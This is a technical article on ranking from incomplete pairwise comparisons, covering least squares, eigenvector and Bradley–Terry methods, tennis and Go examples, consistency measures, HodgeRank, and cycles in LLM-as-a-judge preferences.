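The least-squares weights also follow from a procedure that doesn't measure error, which makes least squares a less arbitrary choice among the many possible error measures. The procedure uses spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every model without forming a loop. The links in a spanning tree are always consistent with one another, so they determine a full set of weights. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean of weight vectors*, proved that the geometric mean of the weights from all spanning trees is the least-squares solution, whether or not entries are missing. Lundy, Siraj and Greco had already shown this for complete matrices.

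The four chains from A to D give different ratios, which can be combined by averaging over the four-model graph's eight spanning trees. Three trees connect A to D through B alone and give a ratio of 4. Three others connect them through C alone and give 2. One tree contains the path from A to B to C to D, with a ratio of 32, and one contains the path from A to C to B to D, with a ratio of 1/4. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 5 and –2, and their average is 1.5.

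The two long, very different chains appear in one tree each, while the short ones appear in three each, so averaging over the trees gives direct evidence more influence without an added rule. This method is impractical for computing a leaderboard, though, because a complete graph of n models has $n^{n-2}$ spanning trees. Ten models give 100 million trees, whereas the linear system for them has ten equations.

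### Why connection guarantees one answer

In *On optimal completions of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2010), Bozóki, Fülöp and Rónyai proved the condition given earlier, that both methods have a unique solution exactly when the comparison graph is connected. For least squares, this is because the sum of squares stays the same along a direction only if changing the weights that way leaves every compared pair's ratio unchanged. In a connected graph, such a change must multiply all the weights by the same factor, which only changes their scale.

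The eigenvalue problem is harder because the largest eigenvalue is not a convex function of the missing entries, so a search could stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. As Tekile explains, writing each missing entry as $e^t$ avoids this, because the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the exponents. Along any straight line, it is either strictly convex or constant. If the comparison graph is connected, it is never constant, so the optimal exponents are unique. If the graph has $s$ separate parts, the optimal exponents form an $(s-1)$-dimensional set.

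The methods require very different amounts of computation on a large leaderboard. In Ameli and colleagues' data on 129 chatbots, 4,801 pairs had no votes. Minimising the largest eigenvalue would mean searching over 4,801 unknowns and computing a new eigenvalue at each step. Least squares requires solving one linear system with 129 unknowns, and Harker's method requires computing one eigenvector of a 129-by-129 matrix.

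### Ranking a winner below the model it beat

In the example, every method ranked B above A even though A beat B directly. Csató and Bozóki call this an ordinal violation, which occurs when model i beats model j directly but i's weight is no larger than j's. If the results contain a cycle, some violation is unavoidable. Violations are harder to accept without a cycle, because at least one order then agrees with every result.

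Csató and Rónyai (2015), in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods*, found that least squares can fail to produce an order that agrees with every comparison, even when one exists. Their smallest example has seven alternatives and eleven comparisons, and every win is by the same ratio b. Alternative 1 beats 2, 6 and 7. Alternative 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4 and 5, 4 beats 5 and 6, and 5 beats 6 and 7. The order from 1 to 7 agrees with all eleven results, but least squares ranks 2 first, with a log-weight of (36/49) log b. Alternative 1, which is unbeaten, has a log-weight of (34/49) log b.

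Alternative 1 loses first place because of its wins over 6 and 7. The fitted weights put it about 1.5 units ahead of each of them, but it beat them by only 1 unit, so these wins pull its weight down. Alternative 2 earned the same margin against much stronger opponents. This correction is sensible if a margin measures how much better one model is, but if the data record only who won, with b as an arbitrary value for a win, there is no evidence that alternative 1 underperformed. The gap in the wrong direction can also be much larger than 2/49, since Csató and Rónyai constructed graphs in which it exceeds any chosen size.

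Bradley–Terry can also produce an ordinal violation. Suppose each of the eleven pairs had the same number of votes, split 52–48. At such narrow margins, expected wins increase almost linearly with the gap in log-strength, so the Bradley–Terry equations nearly match the least-squares equations, and 2 again finishes above 1. An ordinal violation is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer a leaderboard's usual rating.

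The eigenvector method's ranking can also depend on the number used to represent a win, even when the winners and losers stay the same. Csató and Rónyai applied the method to eight alternatives in which 1 beats 2, 7 and 8; 2 beats 3 and 4; 3 and 4 both beat 5 and 6; and 5 and 6 both beat 7 and 8. When every win has an entry of 3, alternative 2 ranks first with a weight of 0.244, ahead of alternative 1 with 0.240. When every win has an entry of 4, alternative 1 ranks first with 0.283, ahead of alternative 2 with 0.266. Least squares ranks 2 first whatever the entry, because changing the entry multiplies all the log-weights by the same factor, which preserves their order.

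### Repairing the worst triad first

*A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries* (Ágoston and Csató, 2022) proposes a third way to fill gaps, based on the inconsistency within each set of three models. For models $i$, $j$ and $k$, the inconsistency is the factor by which the direct entry $a_{ik}$ differs from the product $a_{ij}a_{jk}$, in whichever direction makes the factor at least 1. The method chooses the missing entries to make the largest of these factors as small as possible. Among the fillings that achieve this, it minimises the second largest factor, then the third, and so on. This is called "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words in a similar way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

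In the four-model example, the group A, B, C has a factor of 16 and the group B, C, D has a factor of 8, whatever the value of x. The other two groups of three include the missing entry x. The chain through B gives 4 for x and the chain through C gives 2, so the best x is their geometric mean, which is again 2.83. With this value, these two groups each have a factor of only 1.41.

With one gap and more than four models, the lexicographic method takes the midpoint of the most extreme chains, while least squares averages all of them. In the five-alternative counterexample with chains of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/7, the midpoint is 0.244, compared with 0.1705 for least squares, because the 5/7 chain has as much influence on the midpoint as the two 1/12 chains together. Ágoston and Csató also give a matrix with five alternatives and two gaps in which the lexicographic filling places the second alternative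 above the first, and the other two fillings reverse that order. These results hold whether the weights are computed with the eigenvector method or least squares.

The main argument for the lexicographic filling is that it prevents ordinal violations when every win has the same entry, α, and the wins form no cycle, as Csató (2024) proved in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries*. The result holds for either weighting method. The proof first constructs a reference filling, in which a missing entry is α if a chain of wins leads from one alternative to the other, and 1 if no chain exists in either direction. No group of three alternatives in this filling has an inconsistency above α, so the lexicographic filling cannot have one either.

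Suppose that i beat j. If a third alternative k had a better entry against i than against j, the inconsistency among the three would exceed α, which is impossible. Every entry in i's row is therefore at least as large as the matching entry in j's row, and i's direct win makes at least one strictly larger, so both weighting methods give i the higher weight.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover a real leaderboard. Arena data meet neither of its conditions, because margins vary from pair to pair and cycles can occur. The procedure is also slow. It solves a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints, and Ágoston and Csató report an average of 411 seconds for 19 alternatives with 45 missing entries. Text Arena is much larger, with 422 models that form about 12.4 million groups of three.

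For data with cycles, *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) first looks for an order that contradicts the results as little as possible, then fits weights that respect that order. In the four-model example, this leaves the winner undecided because the order A, B, C, D contradicts only C's win over A, the order B, C, A, D contradicts only A's win over B, and both of those matches ended 60–30.

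### Asking which model is worse

A 60–30 record for A against B is also a 30–60 record for B against A. An analyst could therefore fill the matrix with how many times worse each model did, dividing losses by wins, which swaps every entry with its mirror image. The eigenvector of the new matrix gives the weakest model the largest weight, so taking reciprocals turns it back into a list of strengths. This list matches the original priority vector if the matrix is consistent or there are only three alternatives, but can differ from it otherwise.

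In the four-model example, reversing the question gives weights of 0.305 for A, 0.330 for B, 0.244 for C and 0.121 for D. The order stays the same, but B's lead over D falls from 240 Elo points to 173, although the votes are the same. The cause is again the arithmetic mean. Reversing the question and taking reciprocals replaces it with a harmonic mean, in which the smallest estimates have the most influence. Least squares uses a geometric mean, which gives the same result in both directions, and puts B 196 points ahead of D, between the other two figures. Bradley–Terry also gives the same result in both directions, because exchanging all wins and losses turns every strength into its reciprocal.

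Sometimes the order changes as well. Charles Johnson, William Beine and Theodore Wang published the first example in 1979, soon after Saaty's method appeared. Of its four alternatives, the fourth ranks above the first under the original question (with weights of 22.7 and 18.4 out of 100) but below it under the reversed question (19.3 and 20.1). *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) collects more examples, including one with five alternatives in which the two questions give exactly opposite rankings. All the weights in that example lie between 19 and 21, so the alternatives were nearly tied. But in another example from the paper, the top two alternatives swap places even though their weights differ by about 5 points out of 100, and the matrix is consistent enough to pass Saaty's consistency test.

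Csató shows how this can affect a combined ranking. Two people with exactly opposite preferences judge four alternatives, S, T, U and V, so their combined judgements give no reason to favour any of them. Yet the eigenvector method gives T a higher weight than S for both people (35.0 against 32.4 for the first, 9.05 against 8.86 for the second), so any reasonable average of the two sets of weights puts T ahead of S.

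To measure the usual size of the effect, Csató generated 18 million complete matrices with four to nine alternatives by adding random errors to consistent matrices. The least-squares weights were close to the midpoint between the original and reversed eigenvectors, especially when inconsistency was low. Least squares is therefore a natural compromise when there is no reason to prefer one form of the question, as is the case with a table of votes.

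The eigenvector method can also lower a model's rank when one of its results improves. Bozóki and Csató describe a matrix with six alternatives in which raising the first one's entry against the second from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the first from above the fifth to below it. László Csató and Dóra Gréta Petróczy, who discovered the problem, tested all 24,137,569 matrices with four alternatives and entries on Saaty's scale from 1/9 to 9. They raised one entry at a time by one step and found no such case. In larger random matrices, the problem appeared only when inconsistency was well above Saaty's limit, and its frequency rose to about 2% for the most inconsistent ones. This cannot happen with least squares, because in a complete matrix a better result for i against j raises the product of i's row, lowers that of j's row and doesn't change the others.

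## Turning win counts into matrix entries

An entry of 2 in a comparison matrix can represent a record of 6–3 or 6,000–3,000, because the ratio of wins omits the number of votes. The ratio is also undefined if one side never won. The four-model example avoids both problems, but on a real leaderboard some pairs have thousands of votes and others only a handful. The rule for turning votes into entries can then affect the ranking more than the choice between the eigenvector method and least squares.

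Suppose that X beats Y 6,000–4,000, Y beats Z 600–400, and Z beats X 7–3. The first two results imply that X is 2.25 times as good as Z. If that is correct, Z will still win at least seven of ten votes against X about once in 80 tries, so a leaderboard with thousands of pairs that have few votes is bound to contain such upsets. The three win ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.33, so the ten votes between Z and X produce the largest matrix entry. Least squares then ranks Z first, Y second and X last, contradicting both of the well-supported results. The eigenvector method gives the same ranking, because the two methods always give the same weights for a complete matrix of three models.

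### Ranking 25 tennis champions

Bozóki and colleagues faced both problems in their tennis matrix, which covered the 25 men who had led the official world ranking between 1973 and 2013. Of the 300 possible pairs, 158 (53%) had met at least once. These pairs had played from 1 to 39 matches each, and Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal had played the most. The results contained 50 circular triads.

For pairs in which one player had won every match, the researchers tried two substitutes for the undefined ratio. One of them, which later studies kept, sets the entry to the number of wins plus two, so a 1–0 record becomes 3 and a 10–0 record becomes 12. To allow for the number of matches, they also raised each entry to a power:

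$$t_{ij} = a_{ij}^{\,z_{ij}/39}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the number of matches between i and j. The entry for Djokovic and Nadal stays the same, and the entries for all other pairs move towards 1, most of all for those that seldom met. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *A DEMATEL-Based Completion Method for Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrix in AHP*, applied the plus-two rule and the exponent to the same data, with results such as these:

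| Pair | Record | Entry before the exponent | Entry after the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal against Djokovic | 22–17 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Federer against Roddick | 21–3 | 7 | 3.31 |
| Edberg against Muster | 10–0 | 12 | 1.89 |
| Becker against Connors | 6–0 | 8 | 1.38 |
| Becker against Hewitt | 1–0 | 3 | 1.03 |

The exponent reverses two comparisons between players' records. Without it, Boris Becker's six wins over Jimmy Connors count as more dominant than Roger Federer's 21–3 record against Andy Roddick, and a single win over Lleyton Hewitt counts for far more than Nadal's narrow lead after 39 matches.

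Bozóki and colleagues produced eight rankings, using two weighting methods and two substitutes, each with and without the exponent. They compared the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The eigenvector method and least squares gave very similar rankings, and the choice of substitute also made little difference. The exponent mattered much more. Correlations between rankings with and without it ranged from 0.66 to 0.89. When only the exponent differed, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.83, which corresponds to a typical player moving four or five places. According to Csató and Bozóki, the top three (Nadal, Federer and Pete Sampras) and the bottom three were stable across all eight rankings.

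Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence that the entries matter more than the method. They kept the exponent but filled the gaps differently, by adding up direct and indirect influences in a network. Their ranking was still close to the weighted ranking of Bozóki and colleagues, with the same top three. Their weights also show that the exponent compresses the whole scale. Nadal's weight is 0.0503 and that of Connors, who came last, is 0.0339. Read as odds, these weights would give Nadal only a 60% chance of beating Connors. The weights may still give a sensible order, but they no longer estimate the odds of winning.

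The conversion matters less when all pairs that have met have played the same number of matches. In a Swiss-system chess tournament, two teams meet at most once, so the entries need no correction for the number of matches. *A pairwise comparison approach to ranking in chess team championships* (2016) found that least-squares rankings were robust to the arbitrary scale used to turn match results into entries.

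### Ranking 28 women

*Preference modelling with a graph theoretic approach* (Szádoczki, 2024) reports a similar study of the 28 women who were world number one between 1973 and August 2022. Of the 378 possible pairs, 192 had met, and in 40 of those one player had won every match. The study used only the plus-two rule for these one-sided records. It also capped the exponent, using $z_{ij}/K$ for pairs with fewer than K matches and 1 for all others. The main ranking used K = 80, the number of matches between Chris Evert and Martina Navratilova, and a second used K = 30.

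Serena Williams, Steffi Graf and Martina Navratilova took the first three places. The eigenvector and least-squares rankings had a correlation of 0.999 and differed only in two swaps of adjacent players. Changing K from 80 to 30 also had little effect, with a correlation of 0.998.

This second result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. In least squares, multiplying the logarithm of every entry by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, and lowering K from 80 to 30 does this to all entries except those for the five pairs with more than 30 matches. Three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and each swap involved at least one player from those five pairs. Leaving out the exponent, as in the men's study, would have been a harder test.

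The Bradley–Terry model, which uses no exponent, gave a noticeably different order, with a correlation of 0.860 with the main ranking. Evonne Goolagong rose from 28th to 15th and Tracy Austin from 23rd to 11th. The exponent is a likely reason, because it makes defeats count more against players who repeatedly faced the same strong rivals, as Goolagong did in the 1970s. She lost 26 of her 38 matches against Evert, and the exponent reduces Evert's entry from 2.17 to 1.44. Jennifer Capriati's record against Graf was far more one-sided, with 10 losses in 11 matches, but because they met less often, the exponent reduces Graf's entry from 10 to 1.37.

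The study also removed groups of players and re-ranked the rest. Monica Seles ranked 11th overall, but first of the remaining 19 players without the top nine and last of 19 without the bottom nine. Removing the top nine eliminated her losing records against Martina Hingis (5–15), Lindsay Davenport (3–10) and Venus Williams (1–9), while removing the bottom nine eliminated her 20–3 record against Arantxa Sánchez. Most other players moved less, but a rank in the middle of the list can depend heavily on a few entries.

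### AlphaGo and unbeaten records

In 2017, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, one of the strongest human players, by three games to zero, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI*. The ratio of AlphaGo's wins to Ke's in this match is 3/0, which is undefined.

In *Jie Ke versus AlphaGo*, Chao, Kou and colleagues (2018) used game records from the website Go4Go.net to rank leading Go players of the previous 45 years, and examined how the order changed after the match. AlphaGo already ranked high in the existing Go ranking system because it was undefeated. According to Csató and Bozóki, the new ranking placed it among 14 human grandmasters. Chao, Kou and colleagues also applied their method to all 1,544 players on the site. They computed the weights using cosine similarity rather than as an eigenvector. Every column of a consistent matrix is proportional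 to the priority vector, so the method finds the weights whose direction is closest to that of the columns.

No weighting method can determine from a 3–0 record how much better AlphaGo was. If two players are equal, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning 3–0, and a player a thousand times as strong would win 3–0 almost every time. The plus-two rule sets the entry at 5. Another common correction, which adds half a win to each side, gives 3.5/0.5 = 7. After 60 straight wins, the two rules would give 62 and 121. Most of the apparent lead therefore comes from the choice of rule, and different rules give increasingly different entries as the winning streak grows.

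Bradley–Terry doesn't need a substitute value when one player has won every game against another. AlphaGo's three wins count towards its total, and its rating stays finite as long as the full set of results satisfies Ford's condition. The likelihood makes low ratings for AlphaGo implausible, and its games against other opponents determine how high its rating goes.

### The tennis exponent on a leaderboard

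Two tennis players meet at most a few dozen times, but vote counts in an arena vary much more from pair to pair. If the busiest pair has 10,000 votes, the tennis exponent for a pair with 100 votes is 0.01. An 80–20 result in the smaller pair is more than five standard errors from equality, but the exponent shrinks its matrix entry from 4 to about 1.014, or from 241 Elo points to 2.4. A 5,200–4,800 result in the busiest pair is only four standard errors from equality, but it keeps its full entry of 1.083, worth 14 points.

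The exponent would distort the ratings of new models most. Suppose a new model wins 80 of 100 votes against each of ten established models. Least squares would place it 241 points above its opponents' average without the exponent, but only 2.4 points above with it. If the pair with the most votes then received another 10,000, the new model's lead would fall to 1.2 points, even though none of those votes involved it.

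The exponent treats uncertainty about a lead as evidence that the lead is small. When a shortage of votes produces an entry of 1.014, least squares treats it as a measurement that the two models are almost equal and gives it as much influence as an entry based on 10,000 votes. In the example with X, Y and Z, the exponent restores X to first place but leaves Z above Y, even though Y beat Z 600–400.

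Some shrinkage towards equality is reasonable for small samples, but the amount should depend only on a pair's own votes. For instance, adding five wins to each side gives a 1–0 record a ratio of 1.2, lowers the ratio for an 80–20 record from 4 to 3.4, and barely changes a ratio based on thousands of votes. The number five is still a choice, but it matters less as the pair receives more votes.

### Weighting by precision

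Another solution is to leave the entries alone and give the uncertain ones less influence. If model i won $w_{ij}$ votes against model j and lost $w_{ji}$, with $n_{ij}$ votes in total, the natural logarithm of the win ratio has a standard error of approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{w_{ij}} + \frac{1}{w_{ji}}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{ij}}{w_{ij}w_{ji}}}.$$

For an evenly matched pair this equals $2/\sqrt{n_{ij}}$. Multiplying by $400/\ln 10$ converts it to Elo points, which gives a standard error of about 110 points at 10 votes, 11 points at 1,000 and 3.5 points at 10,000. Statisticians usually weight a measurement by its precision, defined as 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Writing $y_i$ for the natural logarithm of model i's weight, precision-weighted least squares minimises

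$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{w_{ij}w_{ji}}{n_{ij}}\left[\ln a_{ij} - (y_i - y_j)\right]^2.$$

A pair with no votes gets no weight. If two pairs have the same win rate but one has 100 times as many votes, it gets 100 times the weight.

The Bradley–Terry fit applies nearly the same weights without any separate step. Let d be the difference between the logarithms of i's and j's strengths. The votes on this pair contribute

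$$w_{ij}\,d - n_{ij}\ln(1 + e^d)$$

to the log-likelihood. This expression has its maximum at $d = \ln(w_{ij}/w_{ji})$, which is the logarithm of the matrix entry. Its curvature there is $w_{ij}w_{ji}/n_{ij}$, exactly the precision of the entry. Near its peak, each pair's log-likelihood is therefore a constant minus half of that pair's term in the weighted sum of squares. Pairs with many votes have sharply curved peaks, so the fit can depart from their results only at a high cost.

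For X, Y and Z, the two methods agree to within half an Elo point:

| Method, with Z at 0 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted least squares | –51 | –26 | 0 |
| Least squares with the tennis exponent | 26 | –19 | 0 |
| Precision-weighted least squares | 138 | 68 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 138 | 68 | 0 |

The ten votes for X against Z now have almost no effect, because the other two results determine the ratings far more accurately.

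The approximation is poorer when well-sampled results contradict one another. In the four-model example, precision-weighted least squares puts B at 171 points above D, A at 171 and C at 170, compared with 188, 176 and 164 for Bradley–Terry. Both methods give the same order before rounding, but under least squares the gaps between the top three almost disappear. The approximation holds near the peaks, and the cycle keeps the fitted gaps far from them. Precision-weighted least squares also needs a substitute for unbeaten records, since their entries are infinite and their weights are zero.

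Vo and Nguyen, in *Interval-valued fuzzy matrices for ranking from imprecise preferences*, instead represent uncertain preferences by intervals, and apply the method to tennis players. If a pair has rarely met, its interval can stay wide without its centre moving towards equality.

Precision weighting assumes that results disagree only because of sampling error. If voters really do prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, collecting more votes will confirm the cycle, and the pair with the most votes will have the greatest influence on the ratings for no good reason. One remedy, commonly used when pooling medical trials, is to add a fixed variance to every pair's sampling variance. If real preferences depart from a single scale by about 30 Elo points per pair, an evenly matched pair with 1,000 votes should have about 13 times the influence of one with 10 votes, instead of 100 times.

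## Circular triads: measuring cycles and telling them from noise

The four-model example contains two kinds of contradiction. A, B and C form a circular triad, and the ratios around their loop multiply to 16, where a consistent matrix would give 1. The results for B, C and D fit a clear order, but their margins conflict, and the ratios around their loop multiply to 8.

Some measures count circular triads and ignore margins, while others combine circular triads and inconsistent margins in one number. Neither type alone can distinguish cycles in voters' actual preferences from cycles that appear because too few people voted.

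### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed testing a judge's reliability by counting the circular triads in the judge's answers. Suppose every pair of n models has met, and let $s_i$ be the number of opponents that model i beat. In any three models without a cycle, exactly one beat both of the others. Model i is that winner in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ triples, so the number of circular triads is

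$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}.$$

The maximum, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd n and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even n. The coefficient of consistency is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, which is 1 if there are no circular triads and 0 if there are as many as possible.

The formula needs a result for every pair. For incomplete data, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use only the triples in which all three pairs have met. They take the share of these triples that are circular, r, as an estimate of the share among all triples, and compute

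$$\hat\zeta = 1 - r\,\frac{\binom{n}{3}}{T_{\max}}.$$

The denominator in their definition of r is misprinted as the number of pairs, but their later formulas correctly use the number of triples. The factor that multiplies r is 2 for four models and approaches 4 as n grows, so ζ is close to $1 - 4r$ on a large leaderboard.

In the example, only two triples are complete, and one of them is circular. This gives r = 1/2 and an estimate of 0, the lowest value the coefficient can take. If A and D met, the true coefficient would be 0.5 if A won and 0 if D won. Two triples are too few for a useful estimate. If both had been circular, the formula would have given –1, which is outside the coefficient's range.

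The estimate becomes precise with more models, but it is unbiased only if models are paired at random. Arenas have often concentrated votes on models of similar quality, which form cycles more easily. The complete triples would then contain more cycles than the missing ones, and the estimate would understate how consistent the data are. The coefficient also does not reflect margins, so a 46–44 result counts as much as a 90–0 result.

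### Saaty's consistency ratio

Saaty's measure does use the margins. His consistency index is based on how far the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, exceeds its consistent value of n:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda - n}{n-1}.$$

Saaty then computed the consistency ratio by dividing the consistency index (CI) by the random index, which is the average CI of many matrices filled at random with whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. He accepted matrices with a ratio below 0.1 and asked the decision-maker to revise the others.

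Choosing the missing entry in the example to minimise λ gave λ = 4.856, so CI is 0.856/3 = 0.285. Dividing by 0.884, the random index for complete matrices with four alternatives, gives a ratio of 0.32. Csató and Bozóki explain that this ratio is too low because the missing entry was chosen to make the matrix as consistent as possible, while the random matrices had no missing entry to choose. When the comparisons form a spanning tree, the missing entries can always be filled so that CI is zero.

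Ágoston and Csató corrected the random index in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) by removing entries from random matrices and filling the gaps in the same way. For four alternatives and one missing entry, the index falls to 0.583, and the example's ratio rises to 0.49, nearly five times the limit. For m missing entries, a good approximation is to multiply the complete-matrix index by

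$$1 - \frac{2m}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

The positions of the gaps can also change whether a matrix passes the consistency test. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) gives a four-alternative matrix with two gaps in different rows and columns and a CI of 0.0284. The matrix passes with a ratio of 0.093 when the CI is divided by 0.306, the average random index for two gaps, but fails with a ratio of 0.107 when it is divided by 0.265, the index for gaps in those particular positions.

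The correction is useful while someone is still answering questions. In an experiment that Csató and Bozóki describe, a person compared six summer houses in pairs. The uncorrected ratio stayed below 0.1 throughout, but the corrected one jumped after the seventh answer, so that answer was worth checking. Bozóki and colleagues point out that in tennis, however, inconsistency is natural and match results cannot be revised. The same applies to votes already cast in an arena.

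A more serious problem with applying the 0.1 limit to votes is that the consistency ratio depends heavily on how many people voted and how far apart the models are. The limit was designed for one person's judgments of a few alternatives and allows for neither. Suppose a hundred equally strong models have 100 votes for each pair. Any ranking of them is meaningless, and about a quarter of the triples are circular. But most of the win ratios lie between 2/3 and 3/2, far closer to 1 than typical random entries on Saaty's scale, so CI is only about 0.02. Published random indices stop at about 16 alternatives, but the same calculation for 100 gives roughly 1.7. The consistency ratio is therefore about 0.01, well below the limit. With 10 votes per pair, the ratio would be about 0.17 and the matrix would fail, even though the models are still equally strong.

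### Splitting the results into a ranking and cycles

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a measure that works for matrices of any size and needs no random index. The method, HodgeRank, splits the logarithm of every win ratio into two parts. The rankable part is the difference between the two models' scores, as the whole logarithm would be in a consistent matrix. The cyclic part flows around closed loops, so each model's gains and losses in it cancel out.

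The following table gives the split for the example, using base-2 logarithms:

| Pair | Observed | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | –0.125 | 1.125 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| C over A | 1 | –0.125 | 1.125 |
| B over D | 1 | 1.625 | –0.625 |
| C over D | 2 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| Sum of squares | 11 | 4.625 | 6.375 |

The cyclic part is a flow of 1.125 from A to B to C and back to A, plus a flow of 0.625 from B to C to D and back to B. The two flows share the link from B to C, where they add up to 1.75.

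The rankable part is the least-squares solution from earlier. For instance, B's score of 0.5 minus D's score of –1.125 gives the 1.625 in the table. The cyclic part is the residual. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of the squared log-ratios, which is 11 in this example. The cyclic part makes up 6.375 of that, or about 58%, so a ranking can account for only 42%.

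HodgeRank thus keeps the least-squares ranking and adds what Jiang and colleagues call a "certificate of reliability". They weight each pair by its number of comparisons, which makes no difference here because all five pairs have 90 votes. Weighting by precision is also possible.

The method can also detect loops that contain no complete triple. Suppose four models have met only in a ring, and each beat the next by two to one. The results are entirely cyclic, but the coefficient of consistency is undefined because there are no triads to count. Jiang and colleagues call this inconsistency harmonic, and distinguish it from inconsistency around triangles. They suggest that if nearly all the inconsistency is around triangles, the order of close neighbours may be unreliable, but the order of models far apart in the list can still be trusted. The earlier example has no harmonic part, because its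 two triangles account for every loop. Arenas could have long loops because many old and new models never meet.

The cyclic share includes conflicting margins as well as true cycles, such as the flow through B, C and D. It also depends on which models are in the table. Adding a fifth model that loses heavily to the other four, by margins that agree with their scores, would leave the cyclic part at 6.375 but raise the total, so the share would fall even though A, B and C still form a cycle.

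### Cycles that arise by chance

Suppose three models are equally strong. Each of their three matches can go either way, which gives eight equally likely sets of winners. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so the three models form a circular triad one time in four. More votes don't make cycles rarer if the models are exactly equal, because one model in each pair will still lead by a few votes.

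If the models differ even slightly, more votes do remove these chance cycles. Three models spaced 10 Elo points apart form a circular triad about 21% of the time with 101 votes per pair, nearly as often as equal models, but almost never with 10,000. Many neighbours on a leaderboard are this close, so a list of hundreds of models is bound to contain many circular triads caused only by a shortage of votes.

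For a single loop, we can compare the inconsistency with its standard error, which we get by adding the variances of the log win ratios around the loop and taking the square root. For A, B and C, the inconsistency is ln 16, or 2.77, and the standard error is 0.41, so the loop is 6.7 standard errors from consistency. With the same ratios but a tenth of the votes, it would be only 2.1 standard errors away.

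This calculation shows that the margins conflict, but not that the models form a cycle. The loop through B, C and D is also 4.8 standard errors from consistency. Establishing a cycle requires all three majorities to be reliable. They are for A, B and C, where each majority is more than three standard errors from an even split.

A large leaderboard has millions of loops, and some will look significant by chance, so it is better to test them all together. An analyst first fits Bradley–Terry to the votes, then uses the fitted win probabilities to simulate the same number of votes as in the real data for each pair that met. The simulation assumes that one score per model is correct, so any cycles in the simulated votes are noise. The analyst repeats the simulation a few thousand times, measuring the cyclic share or counting the circular triads each time, and checks how often the simulated data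 are at least as cyclic as the real data. In the example, the simulated data would have an average cyclic share of about 4%, far below the observed 58%.

A significant result rules out the Bradley–Terry model, but not necessarily every ranking. B won 80% of its votes against C, C won 80% against D, and B won 67% against D. Given the first two results, Bradley–Terry would require B to win about 94% against D. Strong stochastic transitivity, a weaker condition, requires only that B's win rate against D be at least the larger of the other two win rates, here 80%. The 67% violates both conditions, although the order B, C, D agrees with all three majorities. Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the winner is the model with the higher score after independent noise from the same distribution is added to each score, whatever that distribution is. A violation therefore rules out a wide family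 of single-score models, but does not prove that there is a cycle.

### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Many evaluations replace human voters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two such judges compared answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. They chose four sets of three models, some differing clearly in quality and others only slightly, and counted how often a judge's preferences formed a cycle on a single instruction.

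| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear gap, then a small one | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small gap, then a clear one | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small gaps | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the models were close in quality, as expected if it can detect large differences but not small ones. In every set, GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. The researchers suggest that it could not tell the answers apart and relied mainly on biases such as position.

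These cycles largely disappeared once the judgments were averaged over instructions. Among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found no circular triad in the overall win rates, although a few appeared when they used only one randomly chosen order per comparison. A judge's preferences can therefore be inconsistent on one instruction in twelve without creating any cycle on the leaderboard. The margins still conflicted, however, so a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent depended on the opponent chosen.

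Pokharel and colleagues used the coefficient of consistency to test three small language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a different task: deciding which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care. Llama had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but Qwen produced the most similar rankings when the procedure was repeated with new random samples of pairs. The number of comparisons helps explain why the two measures can disagree. In simulations with a coefficient of 0.5, Kendall's τ between repeated rankings (1 means identical orders) was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100, because each item in the larger set had more comparisons.

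The researchers also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added cases, whereas in their Bradley–Terry simulations it fell towards zero. This is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry than it seems, because the simulations and the real data added cases in different ways. The simulations kept the gap in strength between neighbours fixed, so adding cases widened the range of strengths. With the real data, they drew random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has the same expected share of circular triads as the whole set, whatever model produced the comparisons.

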